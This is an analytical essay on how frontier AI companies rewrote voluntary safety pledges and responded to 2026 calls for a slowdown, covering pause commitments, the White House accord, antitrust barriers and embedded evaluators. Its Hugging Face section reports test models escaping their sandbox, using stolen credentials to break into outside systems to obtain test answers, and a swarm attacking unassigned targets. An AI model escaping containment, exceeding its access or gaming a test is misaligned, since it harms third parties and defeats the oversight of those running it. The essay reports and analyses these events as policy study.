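Until stricter laws take effect, frontier developers mostly work within limits they set for themselves. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no law enforces, so breaking it adds nothing to the expected legal penalty (p × L). Only the norm cost (N) discourages the company from breaking it, while the gain from proceeding (G) and the loss from falling behind (F) may grow every year. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each rewritten such a promise.

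### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google did not renew the contract and drew up a set of AI principles, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) by the privacy group EPIC. The principles had a passage titled "AI applications we will not pursue", which included weapons (Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). Google also ruled out technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments*, 2025).

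The pledge affected Google's business at first. In October 2018 the company withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made no such pledge, kept bidding. In 2022 the Pentagon replaced that contract with one shared among several companies, including Google.

On February 4, 2025, Google deleted the passage. It now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to the Jersey Evening Post (2025). The old wording named things Google would not build, so outsiders who found it building a weapon could say it had broken its promise. They can hardly tell whether Google is keeping the new promise, which describes a process and requires them to judge whether oversight is "appropriate".

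After more than six years, Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. It explained that "democracies should lead in AI development". Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that the change came just weeks after Google's chief executive attended Donald Trump's inauguration.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, as quoted by PC Gamer, the company accepted that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was more specific. If a model needed stronger protection against theft than the company could yet provide, Anthropic would not train another model that was at least as capable: "we will pause training until we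 have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". ASL-3 was its name for safeguards against misuse and against thieves not working for a government.

A footnote in Anthropic's policy already contained an exception. If another developer was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own model would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would also acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

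In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it conceded that this had not yet happened. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

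The new policy still promises delay in some circumstances. They depend on whether a model is "highly capable", which roughly means that it could double the pace of AI progress:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead |
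| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To try hard to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards | No promise of delay |

The last row follows from the other three and describes a race. Anthropic has promised to hold back when it is far ahead or when its rivals are also careful, as a cautious player would in an assurance game. It has made no such promise for the case in which F is highest.

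Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April, after readers questioned the wording, it clarified that it remained free to pause in other cases. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in those cases. The company could honour this statement of intent by considering a pause and deciding against it. The July revision also narrowed the test for automated research. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been.

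Small differences in how the threshold is defined matter because the measurements are close to it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

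On November 10 Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. It now plans to log all critical development work, search the logs for threats, and carry out ambitious security research, none of which requires a pause. Its promises to delay would apply only if it had clear evidence that nobody else was close, or strong evidence that every close competitor was safe. Because OpenAI is automating its research too, it would be hard to show that nobody else was close, and even harder to show that every close competitor was safe.

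The stricter 2025 policy would have required any model that could dramatically accelerate AI development to have at least enough security to keep out thieves working for a state. That rule might not have stopped anything yet, though. Zinner notes that Anthropic does not think its newest released model has met the threshold by itself.

Anthropic's defence of the change is reasonable in outline. But in the two-lab race described earlier, restraint by one lab still achieved a third of the risk reduction that restraint by both would have. To show that pausing while rivals continue makes the world less safe, Anthropic has to argue that its safety research and influence reduce risk by more than that, and that it would lose them by pausing. Nobody has measured how much they reduce risk or how much of them Anthropic would lose.

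Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change led many outsiders to think Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some to consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. That loss of trust is dangerous in an assurance game, where companies hold back only if they expect their rivals to do the same.

Anthropic has a better record on promises that do not slow it down. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding holes in its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, almost three months early. However, in a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left some standard techniques out of others. Keeping these promises takes staff and money, but a company can do so without falling behind its rivals.

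### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set limits that did not depend on what rival companies did. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would develop a model further only if that risk was "high" or lower.

OpenAI added an exception to its safety requirements in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

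The condition about being more protective allows a large drop in safeguards. Suppose a careless rival's model complies with half of all requests for help with a cyberattack, and OpenAI's complies with 5%. OpenAI could let its figure rise to 40% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk therefore has to be the main limit. It makes sense for misuse, because attackers who can already use the rival's model gain less from a second one. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because a rival's uncontrolled system does not make OpenAI's any safer, and losing control of OpenAI's as well would leave two uncontrolled systems.

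OpenAI's managers also decide whether the conditions hold. According to the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The promise to announce any adjustment is the most useful of the four to outsiders, since they can compare it with what the company releases.

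### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

Commitments that many companies made together may be more representative than individual promises. In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded 15 companies to accept eight commitments, including testing models before release, protecting them from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Apple joined in 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. A company that protects its weights well but discloses nothing about it would also score zero, so the scores may understate what companies have done, but outsiders can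 hold companies to their commitments only through what is disclosed.

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, sixteen companies, later joined by four others, agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk by February 2025. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep it below those thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies. The promise to stop has fared worse. Anthropic had cited its 2025 policy as a way of meeting the Seoul commitments, but it now refuses to promise a pause on its own. That refusal is hard to reconcile with the commitments.

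The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which appeared in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, test results and a company survey, with evidence up to June 3. The institute averaged their grades. It does not score the White House or Seoul commitments one by one, but it covers much of the same ground:

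| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Score (A = 4.0) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
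| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

"Existential safety" concerns how companies would keep control of AI far more capable than today's. Four of the eight companies with an earlier grade did worse than in the winter, and only Meta improved. Z.ai and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments, but more than a year after the deadline the institute was still urging each to publish a full framework.

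The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and had gradually reversed earlier bans on military work. Google's abandonment of its weapons pledge was thus part of a wider retreat that included the companies that lead on safety.

These grades are judgments by people who are not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because customers can then add safeguards to suit their needs. Four companies, including Mistral, did not answer the survey, which may have lowered their grades for openness. None of this casts much doubt on the finding about pause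 promises, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts.

The institute publishes the grades partly to put pressure on companies. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies, and that more than half had answered it, after almost no interest at first. But answering a survey takes little effort, and the grades did not stop the retreat from the more demanding promises.

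### The race to the top

Competition can also spread good practices. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and journalists have sometimes had a similar effect.

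Researchers who care about safety can give a rival company a financial reason to adopt a safety practice. Suppose the practice costs the rival $50 million a year, and the rival wants to hire 500 researchers, each worth $2 million a year to it. If a tenth of them go elsewhere because it lacks the practice, it loses $100 million a year. It would then adopt the practice even if its managers cared nothing for safety. But if the practice were a pause that cost $5 billion, losing those recruits would cost less.

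The history of safety frameworks fits this pattern. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. The Seoul commitments then extended the idea to companies that had shown little interest in it. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that such frameworks became a basis for rules in California, New York and the European Union. The White House accord of September 2026 recommended steps like Anthropic's decision to admit embedded evaluators.

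Once a law such as California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, the developer's promise is no longer wholly voluntary. The developer can still rewrite the framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore discourages a company from secretly breaking a promise, but not from withdrawing it openly, as Google and Anthropic did.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic, by racing to build superintelligence, encourages others to race toward it too, as well as toward better safety practices. If even the best practices are inadequate, as he believes, the improvement in safety doesn't justify the added racing. Amodei acknowledges the tension, saying that a leading company has more influence over others but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

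He also accepts that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. This weakens his case for leading, because the only benefit to weigh against the acceleration is the extra influence from being first. Anthropic might get most of the influence with a model slightly behind the best.

Mowshowitz also argues that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise its safety practices whatever really attracted them, so rivals may overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits. He thinks the results are usually good anyway. But a rival that found no effect in its own hiring figures could drop the practices it had adopted.

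Companies outside the group Anthropic recruited sometimes accept weaker performance too. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement.

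Moonshot's precaution suits a model people can download, because users can strip out a filter that blocks dangerous requests but have to train the model further to restore missing knowledge. The precaution made the model less useful to customers who want to find and fix flaws in their own software, which takes some of the same skills. But the loss was small enough that the model remained competitive and was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot did not have to delay the release or give up a market, as a pause or a ban on military work would require.

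### Why companies break their promises

The right remedy depends on why a company withdraws its promise. If it no longer believes in the danger, new evidence might persuade it. If it never held the value behind the promise, it needs penalties or pressure from people who do. If keeping the promise has become more expensive, a rule that binds its rivals could be enough.

| Explanation | What to look for before the change | What to look for afterwards |
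|---|---|---|
| The belief in danger changed | The company's own risk estimates fall, and it can say why | It drops cheap precautions against the same danger along with expensive ones |
| The value was never held | It makes no preparations to keep the promise, or breaks it when keeping it would cost little | It opposes laws that would hold every company to the same limit |
| The cost of keeping it rose | Rivals catch up or the forgone income grows, while its warnings stay the same | It keeps the cheap precautions, and restores the expensive one if rivals accept it too |

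A company can hold a value sincerely but not strongly enough to keep a costly promise. If its norm cost is 30, it will keep a promise that costs 20 and break one that costs 80, even though its values haven't changed. Keeping a promise that costs nothing is therefore little evidence of a company's values, and breaking a very expensive one shows only that those values have a limit. The most informative cases are in between, such as Google's withdrawal from the $10 billion contest or Moonshot's lower score.

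Anthropic's case looks most like one in which a limit became harder to keep. Its warnings have become more urgent, it has kept many less demanding precautions, and it blames competition. Amodei also wants laws that would bind his own company, but such laws could also protect Anthropic's lead, which weakens this evidence. Internal records would be better evidence. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to prepare its staff for possible pauses and to run exercises for them. If it did so seriously, it probably meant to keep its promise to pause. If it never planned for a pause, the promise may have been easy to make only because a pause seemed remote.

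Google did not claim that AI weapons had become less dangerous, so it probably did not drop its pledge because its beliefs about the danger had changed. Its managers may have believed in the pledge in 2018, or they may only have feared losing staff. In 2024 Google fired dozens of workers after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, which suggests that it was less afraid of its employees by then. If Google had kept the pledge mainly because of pressure from employees, it could have dropped it as they lost influence, even without more competition. Internal documents could show whether managers began to reconsider the pledge when rivals won defence contracts or when the protests became less threatening.

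The timing of OpenAI's exception for careless rivals raises some doubt, since The Decoder noted that it came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews. A company that still believed in the danger would usually give up the most burdensome precautions first, so it would help to know how much time the shorter reviews saved and what they missed. Lobbying is another test, because a company that would like to hold back but fears its rivals should welcome a law that restrains them all, unless it has good reason to think the law would not work. The Future of Life Institute urged both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their public policy positions with their stated safety commitments.

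## What changed after AI leaders called for a slowdown in 2026?

Between July and September 2026, many of the top executives and scientists at the leading American AI companies said publicly that AI development might need to slow down. They gave up little by saying so. Their incentives to move fast changed much less than their public statements did. Congress passed no law slowing AI development, investors still expected growth, and no company could be sure that its rivals would hold back.

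### The break-in at Hugging Face

The alarm grew after an accident at OpenAI. The company was testing the hacking skills of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test. The models broke out of the closed test environment, found an unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems. Their target was the answers to the test, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

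Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI disclosed the connection on July 21. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

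Other companies had similar, less serious accidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered outsiders' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed an incident. These accidents gave developers new evidence about the harm they might suffer (H in the decision rule) and the harm they might do to others.

### What the employees asked for

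On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By September 19 it had 1,386 signatories, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They warned that automated research might speed up AI development until nobody could understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that a deliberate slowdown of automated AI research would require.

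The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of those he had spoken to did not want a pause, only the option of one later. Altman said OpenAI had helped word the statement, so its staff risked little by signing, much less than a researcher would have risked by refusing to automate her work.

A statement that is easy to sign can still be useful if it shows people what their colleagues think. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Each researcher can now see that more than a thousand others share the worry, and knows that the others can see this too. In Bicchieri's terms, the statement strengthens the normative expectation that labs should be ready to hold back, but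 it doesn't create an empirical expectation that they will.

Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Another signatory warned that pacing would work only if it was international, and could make things worse if done badly.

### Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies

On September 12, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow the improvement of their models. Days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

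Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack and sacrificed themselves for the group. The break-in did little damage, but he feared that within 6–12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

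In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of the time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now argued that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. He said his values had not changed, but he had come to believe that waiting would achieve more.

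His plan has three steps:

| Step | Who has to act | Does it slow development by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company | Each company, alone if necessary | No |
| Companies in democracies adopt common standards and limits on unchecked progress | Several companies, with government help | Yes |
| Democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate | Rival states | Yes, if they can verify compliance |

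Anthropic committed only to the first step, consistent with its refusal to promise a pause on its own. Amodei wrote that pacing would not mean halting training or technical progress. Bringing in an evaluator does not itself slow development, but an evaluator who can see that a company has slowed down gives that company's rivals a reason to do the same.

Within 24 hours, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. They included Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation before addressing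 safety.

### A "morally binding" accord

Seventeen days after the essay, the companies made a joint promise, though it was not a promise to slow down. On September 29, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

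1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives the reports.

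The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but none of the four layers limits how fast they can improve their models.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". When reporters asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so only its leaders' consciences and other people's disapproval would hold a company to it. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, however, so other people may never learn of a violation.

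The signatories accepted that the steps might eventually make sense as law. Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The administration was less interested in going further, and the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

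### The bill that one senator stopped

On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a law with some of the force that the accord lacked. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, gives its name as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), frontier developers would also have had to:

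- give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release
- put safety plans in place
- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security

Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to address the "patchwork" of state laws, and described AI as an economic and ideological race with China.

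One objection is weak evidence of how the Senate would have voted. Warner said he had met no member of either party who doubted the need to act. Two weeks earlier, Republican John Kennedy had failed to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by the same procedure (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Josh Hawley, also a Republican, supported mandatory testing before release. Cruz was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the Senate majority leader and a Democrat, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that separate bipartisan talks had stalled. Warner expected Congress to be away until after the November midterms.

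His bill would have only partly covered the kind of accident that caused the alarm. The research prototype that helped to break into Hugging Face was for internal use, so the requirement to share models 45 days before release would not have applied. The security controls might have applied, depending on what the board required. OpenAI disclosed its role five days after Hugging Face's announcement, well within the 30-day limit for reporting incidents, but the accord does not require other companies to do the same.

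### Investors, rivals and China

The companies called for restraint while preparing to sell themselves to investors as growth businesses. According to a Reuters report that Basu cites, Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". AI stocks fell in the week after the essay. If a slowdown cut a $2 trillion valuation by 5%, Anthropic's owners would lose $100 billion, which is 100,000 times the maximum fine for violating California's SB 53.

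Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the biggest share sales in history would regulate themselves or maximise their value. A catastrophe would hurt shareholders too, so they have some reason to favour caution. But slowing down would certainly lower the share price straight away, while an accident might never happen and would mostly harm other people.

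The pressure reached beyond the companies' shareholders. Axios attributed about 40% of the American stock market's value to hopes for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations cited a projection that spending on AI equipment and buildings could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027. A government that forced a slowdown would therefore have to worry about pensions and economic growth as well as AI safety.

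Competition with China gave politicians another reason to hesitate. Amodei answered that slowing down from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. That is plausible as long as the slower pace at least matches China's. If American companies went slower than that, their lead would shrink, and how long they could do so before China caught up would depend on the size of the lead.

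The risk of losing ground to a domestic rival was more immediate. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. A binding agreement could provide that assurance, but signing one would be legally risky under American competition law.

### Could the labs lawfully agree to pause?

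Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason," weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds as "per se" violations, without considering any justification. These ordinarily include agreements to limit output, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, concludes that the companies' lawyers may have good reason to advise against a joint pause.

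The danger depends on the design. Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Some versions of the scheme bind the companies more tightly than others:

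| Design | Antitrust risk | Assurance for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Little |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Moderate, because one lab's failed test still holds back another's products | Considerable |
| The labs sign a formal agreement to pause together | High, because a court might treat it as a per se violation | Strong |
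| Congress requires a halt at specified thresholds | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Strong among the companies it binds |

Firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating would help a pause last, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement.

A pause might fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead acknowledges that judges might be more lenient towards an AI pause, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who have no dealings with the companies. But a company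 would have to spend years in court to find out. If it lost, it could owe three times the damage it had caused. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

Antitrust risk can undo the effect of a norm. In the earlier game between two labs, a norm that lowered the payoff from racing by 3.5 left each lab with 5 if both slowed down and 4.5 if it raced alone, so a lab that trusted its rival would slow down. Suppose a joint pause gives each lab a 10% chance of paying 10 in damages. The expected payoff from slowing down together falls to 4, which is less than the 4.5 from racing alone. Each lab then does better by racing even if it is certain that the other will slow down, so the labs are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

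Felstead does not want a general antitrust exemption for AI companies, because the industry is already concentrated and a safety agreement could hide ordinary collusion. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and he suggests that they explain when they would apply the rule of reason to a pause. A statute would be cleaner, but he considers it the least likely remedy in the near term.

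Altman was nevertheless right that OpenAI could act without an antitrust exemption. A company that decides on its own to give evaluators access, delay a model or spend more on safety has made no agreement with a competitor. Antitrust law explains why the labs have no binding joint pause, but not why each kept up its own pace.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The clearest change in conduct after the September essay was the arrival of outside evaluators. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

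OpenAI followed in mid-November, naming four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026): METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. This gives OpenAI more evaluators, but each sees only what falls within the scope it has agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf objected that the government requires banks to accept supervisors, and that banks take them seriously because of the threat of heavy fines. Without that threat, he expected evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal. He also argued that an evaluator who does the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the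 salary will eventually apply for a job there, and may not want to offend a future employer.

METR's first work under the new arrangement partly answers him. On November 5, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which an evaluator that cared only about pleasing Anthropic would be unlikely to publish.

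However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The reason is credible, since revealing how to do research faster would make the race worse. But outsiders, including a rival deciding whether to slow down, have to trust METR's conclusion because they cannot check most of the best evidence for it. No law requires the arrangement, so Anthropic could also end it.

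### The share sale and the new models

OpenAI's decision to postpone its stock market listing looks like a larger sacrifice. Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", and the company ruled out a listing in 2026. Staying private spares managers some pressure from shareholders who want quick results. But the delay did not leave OpenAI short of money. Basu reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it would give up only about 2% of its shares.

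OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to delay its listing, since it is harder to sell the public shares in a company that has just lost control of its own agents. The fall in AI stocks cannot have prompted the original decision, because Altman announced it the weekend before they fell. Anthropic, whose chief executive had started the discussion, went ahead with its plans to list.

OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing products. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI presented new tools meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. On November 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new frontier model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The next day, it disclosed that it had met its own threshold for accelerated research.

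These releases do not break the September promises, because Amodei had said that training and technical progress would continue, but they show how little he had promised. Nobody said what rate of improvement would be too fast, so no release could violate the call for pacing.

### Why nobody can measure the effect on pace

Several of the year's restraints came before the calls for a slowdown, and others had more than one cause:

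| Change | When | Relation to the calls |
|---|---|---|
| Government order encouraging 30 days of access to models before release | June | Earlier |
| Federal restrictions on releases by Anthropic and OpenAI | June and July | Earlier |
| OpenAI's pause in training and new security restrictions | From July 20 | Followed the break-in, a week before the employees' statement |
| Federal bills on testing and a "kill switch" | July 21 and 23 | Earlier |
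| OpenAI's postponed listing | September | Announced on the same weekend as the essay |
| White House accord | September 29 | Later, but also after a series of accidents |
| Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | October and November | Later, as both companies had said in September |

Some of the year's clearest delays came from the government. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it, according to Nolan. The executive order on early access was weaker because it only encouraged companies to cooperate. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts had asked for 90 days instead of 30. Since June, Anthropic had also been calling for compulsory testing and a way to coordinate a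 pause.

Politicians' proposals became stricter over the summer. The bill Warner introduced on July 21 proposed a voluntary system for reporting incidents, but his September bill proposed making reporting compulsory. The employees and executives may have encouraged him, but so may the accidents, and he had other reasons to act in an election year. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence" in Washington.

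METR's estimate is not enough to show whether the statements slowed AI development, because it covers only one company in October, just weeks after the essay. Much of the improvement in models that month also came from research done and computing contracts signed before September.

A more basic problem is that nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have moved if Amodei had said nothing. Suppose its models would have improved at 2.2 times the earlier rate, but extra caution reduced this to 2 times. Caution would then have slowed progress by 9%, but an observer would see only that the rate had doubled. They would see the same thing if the rate would have doubled anyway.

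Company records could narrow the uncertainty by showing how long researchers waited before using each new model to build the next one, whether managers cancelled or postponed training runs, and whether they gave safety as the reason at the time. The records would have to cover all of a company's work, because slowing one project can free processors for another, as OpenAI's August restrictions did.

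### Alarm, advantage or lack of assurance

Observers disagree about why the leaders called for a slowdown. One explanation is that they were frightened. The signatories included scientists who knew the technology in detail, the accidents gave them new evidence of danger, and OpenAI did pause training in July. But the New York Times reported on September 29 that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking other companies. If the leaders became afraid only after an embarrassing accident, their fear may fade along with the embarrassment.

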